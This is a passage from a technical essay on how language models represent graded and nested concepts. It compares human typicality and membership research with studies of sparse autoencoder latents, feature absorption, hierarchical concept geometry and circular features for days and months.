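A latent for birds may activate more strongly on one text than on another for several reasons. The first text may describe something that belongs more fully to the category, or a more typical bird, such as a robin instead of a penguin. It may give better evidence that the thing described is a bird. Birds may also be more prominent in it, as they are on a page about robins compared with a novel in which one robin lands on a fence. For a harm latent, prominence includes severity, since a worse injury is more of what the latent responds to.

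An experiment can distinguish these interpretations by changing one thing at a time. Each column below gives the expected change in activation strength if it measures the quantity named in the heading.

| Change in the text | Membership | Typicality | Confidence | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin replaces a penguin | same | stronger | same | same |
| A clear sighting of a robin replaces a doubtful one | same | same | stronger | same |
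| A page about a robin replaces a passing mention | same | same | same | stronger |
| A chair replaces bookends (furniture latent) | stronger | stronger | perhaps stronger | same |

Membership changes only in the last row, and typicality changes with it. Confidence may change too, because a network could be unsure how people use the word "furniture". Adding information to the text helps test for confidence, because more facts can settle whether a half-hidden animal is a bird but not whether bookends are furniture. If the activation strength stays intermediate however much the text explains, it probably doesn't measure confidence.

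With many texts, a researcher could fit

$$a = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_P P + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the latent's strength, $M$ the share of people who count the thing as a member, $T$ its typicality rating, $C$ the strength of the evidence and $P$ the share of the text that concerns it. The fit is informative only if the texts include enough cases where the four differ. Steering can then test what the network uses the strength for. Strengthening the bird latent on a text about penguins might make the model readier to infer that penguins have feathers, or to rate them as good examples of birds. It might also just make the model write more about birds, which would point to prominence.

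### Typicality and membership in people

Psychologists met the same problem with human ratings, because a rating of how good an example something is doesn't show whether it is only partly a member of the category. In Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings of 552 items, orange was among the best examples of fruit and squash among the poorer ones. Rosch and Mervis proposed that such ratings depend on cue validity, meaning how well an item's attributes predict its category.

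In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets without clear boundaries.

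Changes in a person's own answers are better evidence of a graded concept than disagreement between people. If 60% of people call chess a sport, each person might have a sharp concept of sport that differs from other people's. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, points out that neither differences between people nor individual inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement. People were more consistent with themselves than with one another, so part of the disagreement reflects stable differences between them, but individuals also changed their answers. We would expect such changes if the concept were graded, though a sharp concept with a noisy decision process could produce them too.

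*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) gives the clearest reason not to treat typicality as degree of membership. The study repeated Rosch's rating task with fruit, sport, vehicle and vegetable, and added four categories that have definitions, namely odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings for all eight. Someone may rate 7 a better odd number than 1,083, for example, even though both fully meet the definition. People were also faster to confirm that the better examples were members, even in the well-defined categories. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but still gave graded ratings for them.

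Like Rey, Armstrong and colleagues separate a concept's defining core from the procedure people use to identify examples quickly. A latent could easily be part of that procedure. If a network had a latent for odd numbers that activated more strongly on 7 than on 1,083, the difference would be no evidence about whether the network treats oddness as a matter of degree.

### One scale with two readings

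Osherson and Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must have different sources, since a robin and a penguin are both fully birds but differ in typicality. Hampton replies that both can come from one scale of similarity. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership rises only in a borderline region and then stays at 1. If the borderline region runs from $L$ to $H$, with its midpoint at $T$, Hampton's smooth version of membership at similarity $S$ is

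$$M(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & S \le L \\ 2\left(\frac{S-L}{H-L}\right)^2 & L < S \le T \\ 1 - 2\left(\frac{H-S}{H-L}\right)^2 & T < S \le H \\ 1 & S > H. \end{cases}$$

With $L = 2$, $H = 6$ and invented similarities to furniture, the two quantities look like this:

| Item | Similarity, and so typicality | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 1 | 0 |
| Bookends | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| Lamp | 5 | 0.88 |
| Wardrobe | 7 | 1 |
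| Chair | 9 | 1 |

Hampton plotted McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 items in 17 categories, using the share of "yes" answers as the degree of membership. An S-shaped curve fitted the data well. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton's earlier analysis of the same data, also found systematic departures from the curve. Some arose because unfamiliar items got lower typicality ratings, or because an item was associated with the category for reasons unrelated to membership.

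A defender of sharp concepts could say that each person has a sharp border that moves from one occasion to the next. This account fits judgments of colour. When people judged pairs of shades between blue and purple, they violated the order of the shades only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. The account fits less well for categories like furniture or fruit. In an unpublished study by Hampton, people's answers about two borderline items were practically independent, whereas a single moving border would shift both answers together.

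The strength of a simple latent behaves like typicality in this scheme. It keeps rising as the vector extends further in the latent's direction, whereas membership stops at 1. Raw strength therefore cannot be a membership grade, although a later layer could compute one from it using a function that levels off at high values. In Hampton's example of this difference, the top two keys on a piano are both undoubtedly high notes, although one is higher than the other.

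Hampton notes that for concepts built around an extreme, such as "bully", cases become more typical as they become more extreme, whereas the typical fruit lies nearer the middle of its range. Harm may resemble "bully" in this respect. If so, torture is a more typical harm than assault, and strength along a direction would track typicality better than closeness to an average case.

### What weak activations contain

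Sparse autoencoders themselves embody different answers. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends them for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That is a sharp reading. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a design called JumpReLU, in which a threshold $\theta$ first decides whether a latent is active and a magnitude follows. With $z = w \cdot x + b$,

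$$f(x) = \begin{cases} z & z > \theta \\ 0 & z \le \theta. \end{cases}$$

This is close to Hampton's scheme with the borderline region shrunk to a point. Membership switches on at $\theta$, and the strength above $\theta$ can measure something else. But an engineer chose to put a jump there, so a jump in a latent's strength isn't evidence that the network itself has one.

Weak activations offer a better test. If activation strength measured degree of membership, a furniture latent should be weakly active on bookends and rugs, and a reader should still recognise the concept there. But *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that many latents are interpretable only at high activation strengths. Superposition would explain this, since a latent can pick up interference from other concepts, like the absent feature that came out at 0.31 in the pentagon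 network.

Quirke and colleagues forced every latent's activation to be either 0 or 1. The latents became easier to interpret, but the activation vectors were reconstructed less accurately, so the discarded strengths had carried information about the vectors. The binary autoencoders also produced more latents that were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. After an adjustment for how often latents were active, the ordinary autoencoders scored slightly better for interpretability. Much of what activation strength conveys is therefore unrelated to the latent's apparent concept or to degree of membership in it.

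### Clusters without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with the classic human data. They digitised two sets of Rosch's ratings and those of McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They extracted vectors for the items from more than 40 models. Some were static vectors, which a model assigns to a word before any processing. Others came from the hidden layers as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin."

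To test categories, they ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories and computed the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two groupings:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - E}{\bar H - E}.$$

Here $I$ is how much information an item's cluster gives about its category, $E$ is the average of $I$ for random groupings with the same sizes, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the two groupings, which equals $I$ when they are identical. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose four birds and four pieces of furniture fall into two clusters of four, each with one misplaced item. Then $I$ is 0.189 bits, $E$ is 0.115 and $\bar H$ is 1, so the AMI is only 0.08, even though six of the eight items are in the right cluster. An AMI of 0.55 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the items are sorted correctly.

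The average AMI was about 0.45 for static vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement appeared in roughly the first fifth of training.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and that of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. They compared it with the human ratings by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the items. With no ties, it is

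$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. If people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin and a model ranks them as eagle, chicken, robin, sparrow, penguin, then $\rho = 0.2$. Most of the models fell below that level.

| Model | Rosch 1975, static | Rosch 1975, best clustering layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, static | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best clustering layer |
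|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

Word2Vec, a 2013 model with only one fixed vector per word, did better than every large chat-style model. The layers that separated categories best usually tracked typicality worse than the static vectors did. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the boundaries of categories but miss the structure inside them.

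They explain this by compression. Their measure is the sum of $I(X;C)$, the information needed to identify items by cluster, and the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. This part of the argument is weak because k-means, which produced the models' clusters, is designed to make that squared distance small, whereas nobody fitted the human categories to a model's vectors. The human categories would probably score worse even if the model represented typicality perfectly.

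### Limits of the cosine test

The low correlations are harder to dismiss, but they come from a narrower test than whether a network represents typicality. A static vector in a model like Llama is only the input to later layers. Many words are also split into several fragments, whose vectors Shani and colleagues averaged, though they found no relation between the number of fragments and the results. When the model processes the sentence "This is a robin", its hidden layers don't need to compute how good an example of a bird a robin is.

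Cosine similarity also combines all the differences between two vectors into one number. "Robin" and "bird" differ in word frequency and generality as well as in meaning, and these differences can hide a direction along which robins score higher than penguins. Shani and colleagues compared whole vectors, so their results do not directly apply to the activation strength of a latent or the output of a probe.

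Combining categories may lower the correlations further. The significance markers in the paper's tables are consistent with a single correlation over all items in a dataset. If "bird" lies closer to every bird than "furniture" does to any piece of furniture, a penguin will rank above a chair, even if the model orders the items within each category exactly as people do.

Both halves of the result also depend on the method. K-means puts each item in exactly one cluster, so a high AMI can't be evidence for partitions over overlapping sets. Some details are also inconsistent. The text describes similarity to the category's name, but the table captions describe similarity to the centre of a cluster. The static AMI scores listed for individual datasets are 0.16–0.27 for BERT-large and under 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, far below the reported average of 0.45.

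The study required access to internal vectors, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Its largest models have about 70 billion parameters.

### Typicality in what models write

Models look more sensitive to typicality when researchers examine their answers. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian categories and compared two sentences that each called an example a type of the concept. The first sentence used the example that comes to people's minds most readily, and the second used the one that comes least readily. The study tested whether the first sentence had lower perplexity, meaning that its words were more predictable to the model. Models did well compared with those in earlier studies, which had found only moderate correlations with human judgments. They did best on categories in which one example clearly dominated people's answers.

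In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5 models, to name one member of each of 96 categories. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in published norms. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Word frequency doesn't explain the choices, since the models' most common answer was the most frequent of the words they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables.

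The models clearly have favourite examples, but that doesn't establish that they grade the other examples by degree of membership. Orange was 14% of people's first answers for fruit and only 3 of 828 model answers, so we can learn little from the census about how a model would rank the examples below the top. In the open models that Parikh could follow through training, the base model already ranked the common favourite first among the leading answers in 56–68% of categories, and fine-tuning then strengthened this preference, bringing the written answers much closer to the favourite.

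Models' ratings show more of a gradient. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category (the feature's cue validity). Across 64 general statements about categories, individual models' estimates correlated with people's at 0.38–0.85 for the first question and 0.34–0.77 for the second. If typicality depends on cue validity, as Rosch and Mervis proposed, many models have the information to judge typicality, even if cosine similarity doesn't reveal it.

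A model's answers are a poor way to separate typicality from confidence. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected 100 word associations per cue word from each of three models, using 490 cue words. The associations that a model gave high probability tended to be common among people, and sampling more randomly generally produced less common ones. A latent that tracked only the probability of the next word could therefore look like a latent for typicality.

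Models' agreement with people also varies by subject. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared which events people and models consider typical, using 28 combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both kinds of item, where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement. Typical birds and trees may be easier to learn from text than typical behaviour, which is closer to what matters for harm.

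A more useful measure of the vectors themselves would separate typicality from borderline status. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, do this for posts from 28 Reddit communities. They average each community's vectors into a prototype and measure each post's distance to its community's prototype. They also compute a margin, the distance to the nearest other prototype minus the distance to the post's own. In the harm-and-care example, torture is 4 from the harm prototype and surgery is 3.2, but torture's margin is 4.9 and surgery's is 0. Torture is less typical than surgery on this measure, but much farther from the border. The prototypes of the mental-health communities partly matched an expert table of shared symptoms, and further training on the community labels improved the match. This is evidence that distances between categories are meaningful,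 but Zhu and colleagues did not compare distances within categories with human typicality ratings.

### Vague words and numeric actions

A borderline case can arise in two ways. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has an unclear border. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague, because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of these has doubtful cases. If a harm latent activates at intermediate strength on an insult, the insult might therefore fully match one meaning and not match another at all. Averaging over the meanings would give a number between 0 and 1 even if each meaning either applied or didn't.

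*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) studies how a model turns vague words into exact actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the exact share of time. Tabach tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in a total of 6,620 runs. When the model wasn't told the current share and randomness was turned off, the ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%.

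When the instruction stated the current share, the effect of the word depended on how high that share already was. When the share started at 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to a share about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones did. When it started at 75%, all ten words led to 80%. When it started at 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. Several strong words led to no change every time, while the weak words always led to a small change.

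Some of this dependence is reasonable, since people also interpret vague words by context. A tall five-year-old, for example, is shorter than a short adult. The model gives four words the same value, which looks more like a few sharp steps than a smooth scale. But this pattern is in the output, and the model may represent all four words differently and then output 50% because it is a round number. Recording the activations for the ten words would show where the distinctions disappear. Tabach has not yet tested people on the same task, so it is unclear how many distinct values they would use.

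### Consequences for sharp and graded models

Membership can be sharp even when strength is graded, as the odd numbers show. A defender of partitions or overlapping sets can treat activation strength as typicality, confidence or intensity, and place the border at a value above which differences in strength no longer affect membership. The poor interpretability of weak activations suggests that this value is often above zero. This view can be tested, because it predicts that if the bird latent is above the border for both a robin and a penguin, the model should be equally likely to infer that each has feathers, however much the latent's strength differs between them.

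A graded model needs evidence from borderline cases. Activation strength on lamps, rugs and bookends would have to track the proportion of people who count them as members of the category, stay intermediate even when the text leaves nothing unknown about the object, and affect what the model infers about it. None of the language model studies above tested all three conditions together. The results of Shani and colleagues count against one specific version, in which a network stores typicality as closeness to the category's name in the whole activation space. They leave open versions that measure closeness only along the dimensions relevant to the concept, as separate tiles of archetypes would. Even if a latent matched human typicality ratings perfectly, it would support graded typicality, and graded membership would still have to be tested on borderline cases such as bookends.

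## Concepts nested inside other concepts

A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so anything true of all animals is true of robins. Learned values rely on the same kind of inference. A chatbot that has learned to avoid harm should refuse to help with a poisoning because poisoning is a kind of harm, even if poison never appeared in its training.

One crisp partition cannot contain both "bird" and "animal", since a robin would then lie in two cells. The partition model needs a series of partitions, from coarse to fine, in which each finer cell lies inside one coarser cell. The cells form a tree, so every member of a class also belongs to the classes above it. But a class in a tree has only one immediate parent, so the tree cannot place cats directly under both pets and mammals, neither of which contains the other. Overlapping sets can also be nested, with robins inside birds and birds inside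 animals, but any set may lie inside several others, so cats can be inside both pets and mammals.

When each concept has its own prototype, a broad concept may not contain a narrower one. Under Zadeh's definition, one graded concept contains another if every item's grade in the first is at least as high as its grade in the second. Suppose the typical penguin lies at a distance of 3 from the typical bird, and grades fall off as in the harm-and-care example. The typical penguin then has a penguin grade of 1 but a bird grade of $e^{-9/10}$, or 0.41, so "bird" does not contain "penguin". Increasing the width of "bird" from 10 to 100 raises the bird grade to 0.91, which is still too low. The concepts nest only if membership in "bird" levels off at 1 over a region that includes penguins, as it does in Hampton's scheme.

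A car seat is a sort of chair and a chair is furniture, but few people would call a car seat furniture. Prototypes allow for such exceptions, which may be an advantage for modeling human concepts.

### Perpendicular steps down the tree

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometry for chains of nested concepts. They worked with the vector of weights that a language model uses to score each token as the next one. They first whitened these vectors, which means rescaling them so that the vocabulary's vectors spread equally in every direction.

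Park and colleagues start from the requirement that steering a model by adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between birds and mammals, or between "dog" and "cat". All animal words must therefore extend equally far along the animal vector, so a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. With a suitable choice of vector length, every member scores 1 on its concept and every non-member scores 0. Membership is therefore sharp, although they expect the scores in real models to scatter around these two values.

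In a two-dimensional example, bird words lie at (2, 2), mammal words at (2, −2) and all other words at (0, 0). The vectors $\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0)$, $\ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, 2)$ and $\ell_{\text{mammal}} = (2, -2)$ then meet the requirement. The step from animal to bird is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the animal vector:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

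Park and colleagues prove that, for any parent and child concepts whose vectors meet the requirement, the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. They represent a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, by a polytope with one value's vector at each corner. In the example, which has only the values bird and mammal, the polytope is the line segment between their vectors.

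Park and colleagues took from WordNet the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, and estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the step from it to its child's vector was also close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. In one steering calculation, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. However, the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual word pairs did shift.

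### What the right angles are worth

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) already uses these right angles as a design rule for image concepts. But they may be weak evidence of what a model has learned, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and for word vectors from an untrained model.

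The reason is that whitening pushes word vectors towards right angles. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call the first three "bleggs" and the first one a "lant", and represent each class by the average of its word vectors. The blegg vector has a dot product of 1/3 with both the lant vector and itself, so the difference between the two class vectors is perpendicular to the blegg vector, even though both classes are made up. (This relation fails for sums, which the post uses instead of averages.) Gemma has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly so, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

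Park and colleagues ran a control that partly answers the objection. They shuffled the word vectors and drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so some birds in the bird sample were missing from the animal sample. The cosine then fell to about −0.2, because a missing word contributed nothing to the animal vector. With the real vectors, it stayed near 0, so the birds left out of the animal sample must have something in common with the animals in it. The right angles themselves add little to that finding. They also disappear without whitening, and Park and colleagues note that their whitening method applies only to the final layer.

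*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reproduced the near-right angles in Gemma 2B and offered a simpler explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In the paper's example of organisms, the fitted measure of co-occurrence drops by about 70% with each step along the tree. From this pattern alone, Nava and Wyart derived word vectors whose main directions separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. The derived vectors also have the near-right angles, and the vectors from both Gemma and the older word2vec method match the prediction much better than chance. A model can therefore acquire this geometry without any special mechanism for nested categories.

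Co-occurrence is symmetric, though, while inclusion is not, since every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested whether concept vectors capture this asymmetry in mathematics, where definitions determine which classes contain others. A concept's vector was the average activation on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. In four models, these vectors reflected how far apart two concepts are in the network of definitions. But texts about a concept scored higher on the vector of a concept that contains it than on that of an unrelated concept at the same distance in only 49–55% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Using Park and colleagues' estimator did not help.

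The models nevertheless had the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on classes it had not been trained on. The hardest false statements were near misses, in which the object belongs to the wider class but not the narrower one. The probe ranked true statements above near misses about 85% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 98% in one with 32 billion. A researcher who averages texts about harm may therefore get a vector that measures closeness to the topic, even if the model also represents which acts are harms.

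### From a category to its members

A nested concept is useful because members inherit what is true of the class. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested this inheritance in ten Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as planes and "fast". The feature should carry over to red planes, become more likely for planes with strong engines, become less likely for planes with broken engines, and be least likely for slow planes. For each phrase, Mun and colleagues compared the probability of the feature word with that of the model's most likely next word.

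| Expected order of scores | Share of pairs in that order |
|---|---|
| Planes at least about as high as red planes | 71% in the smallest Pythia model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Strong engines above plain planes | 82% in the smallest Pythia model, about 50% in the largest models |
| Red planes above broken engines | 45–58% across models |
| Broken engines above slow planes | 10–24% across models |

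The first row is weak evidence of inheritance, because a model could pass that test even if it gave red planes a much lower score than planes in general. Mun and colleagues observe that larger models increasingly favour the bare statement over its variants. The other rows are clearer. Models hardly distinguish an irrelevant detail from one that undermines the feature. They also usually rate "fast" as more likely after "slow planes" than after planes with broken engines, perhaps because opposites often appear together in text.

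To test whether training data cause this, Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million parameters on stories that mentioned two invented categories. When the stories only repeated the bare rule, the feature was at least as likely for the category as for its irrelevant variants in 90% of tests, but a strengthening detail made the feature more likely in only 3%. A mixture of rules, examples, exceptions and explained contexts gave the best overall pass rate, at 51%, only slightly above the 47% for repetition.

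These features are defaults that allow exceptions, unlike "has feathers" for birds. Under set inclusion, a subset inherits only the features shared by every member of the larger set, so this account doesn't predict how "fast" should vary among planes. A graded account does predict such variation, but the tested language models mostly failed to show it. The results come from word probabilities, not activation vectors, so a model might represent the variation without using it to choose the next word.

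### Splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders often represent nested concepts poorly, even when the network itself represents them well. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent, such as "mathematics", with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry". In feature absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't activate on some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent activates instead.

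In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied both with a simple task in which Gemma-2-2B had to name a word's first letter. One autoencoder had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that particular word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction.

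Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. The model therefore used the information that "short" starts with S, which the autoencoder had stored in the "short" latent. Every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, had some of this absorption, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more.

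Absorption can matter even when it is rare. Suppose a harm latent should be active on 100 kinds of harmful request, and a poisoning latent absorbs the five that involve poison. The harm latent's recall is 95%, and with no false alarms its F1 is 0.97. But it misses every request about poison, however the request is worded. Random errors at the same rate would be spread across all kinds of request, and rewording a missed request would usually activate the latent. A random spot check of 20 of the 100 kinds would include none of the five about a third of the time.

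Absorption arises because training penalises an autoencoder for using many latents. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector for "short" contains $p + c$. The autoencoder can rebuild it with two latents, each with a value of 1, or with one latent that points along $p + c$ and has a value of $\sqrt{2}$:

| Solution | Error | Active latents | Sum of values |
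|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent for $p + c$ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The second solution has a smaller penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. It works because "short" always starts with S. If $c$ sometimes occurred without $p$, the merged latent would wrongly add $p$ to those vectors.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an autoencoder on four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first feature was inactive whenever the second feature was present. Since the true features were known, this error could only come from the autoencoder, which had represented a set and its subset as two sets that do not overlap. Latents that exclude each other are therefore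 poor evidence that the network itself uses a partition.

A strong penalty can also erase the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, with $k$ members present at once. If each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, coding them separately costs $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, which is cheaper when

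$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two members and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch occurs at a penalty of 0.5. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings.

### Autoencoders that allow for nesting

Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation vector by itself. If the smallest dictionary contains a "starts with S" latent but no "short" latent, training pushes the "starts with S" latent to fire on "short" too. Matching-pursuit autoencoders instead choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. After the contribution of an "animal" latent is subtracted, the remainder is perpendicular to that latent's direction, which fits the geometry described by Park and colleagues.

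Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, say that both designs solve the problem only partly. They also criticise the usual test for finding parents and children among latents, which requires only that the parent be active nearly whenever the child is. In one of their autoencoders, a latent for time words such as "weekdays" and "morning" met this test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another latent, which had no clear meaning and was active on 20% of all tokens, met the test as the parent of many others. So even when one latent's receptive field contains another's, the second concept may not be a kind of the first.

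Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent and allows it to be active only when the parent is. Each level, together with those above it, must also rebuild the activation vector, which pushes the parent's direction to contribute to the child's concept. With an average of 80 active latents in each model, the Tree SAE equalled or beat a Top-K and a Matryoshka autoencoder on splitting and absorption, and made fewer errors in pairing parents with children. At other sizes it generally did about as well as the Matryoshka design. So its main gain over Matryoshka is an explicit hierarchy, not a large further drop in absorption. A strict tree also allows each concept only one parent, but "cat" needs both "pet" and "mammal".

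*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that the benchmark SAEBench measures absorption as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. Researchers have to choose a concept before measuring its absorption, so a low score for first letters does not guarantee a low score for harm.

### Whether there is one right level

Splitting a concept is not necessarily a fault. One autoencoder in Chanin and colleagues' study had one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. Both classes are real, and so is their union, so whether one latent or two is better depends on the purpose. People do have a preferred level of generality. In Rosch's account, which *A model of the emergence and evolution of integrated worldviews* (2010) summarises, "cat" is the basic level between the broader "animal" and the narrower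 "tabby". But nothing in an autoencoder's training favours that level. Its size and sparsity largely determine how finely it divides concepts, and where a concept varies continuously, there may be no natural place to stop dividing.

The concepts that result from splitting can still be divided further. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

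Splitting is a fault when the network uses a general concept that the dictionary no longer contains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into commas, periods and question marks with no latent left for the whole class. A researcher can check for this by fitting a probe for the general class and testing whether removing the probe's direction changes how the model handles every kind of punctuation. If it does, the network uses the general concept. Absorption is always a fault of the dictionary, because "starts with S, except for 'short'" is not a level in any sensible hierarchy.

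## Concepts that vary continuously

Temperature, colour, age and political leaning all vary continuously. A dictionary can always split "hot" into "hot" and "very hot", and there is no natural point at which to stop. A network may store the values of such a concept along a manifold, a curved shape with few dimensions on which nearby points stand for similar values. This shape does not obviously fit any of the three models, since it is neither a set nor a prototype.

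### Seven points on a circle

A single direction can store temperatures, which run from one end of a scale to the other, but it cannot store the days of the week with equal steps between neighbours, including Sunday and Monday. Each step would go up or down by the same amount, and seven steps would have to lead back to the start, which is impossible because an odd number of equal steps cannot cancel. The twelve months could go up six steps from January and back down six, but February and December would then share a position.

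In two dimensions, the days fit on a circle:

$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6,$$

with Monday at $k = 0$. The horizontal coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Only the vertical coordinate distinguishes the two days in each pair.

Bending a line also makes its values easier to pick out. On a straight line, no single latent can be active only on a middle value such as Wednesday. On the circle, a latent that points at Wednesday with an offset of −0.8 is active only on that day. Bending also helps with insulin, where latents that depend only on the dose could not separate the harmful doses from the right one. If the network stores a dose that is off by $x$ at the point $(x, x^2)$, one latent that depends on the second coordinate can be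 active both on doses that are too low and on those that are too high.

### Circles, a sphere and a twisting curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and plotted the part of each activation vector that a group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for two other groups showed the same arrangement for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They call such a shape irreducible because no rotation splits it into coordinates that vary independently or into parts that never occur together.

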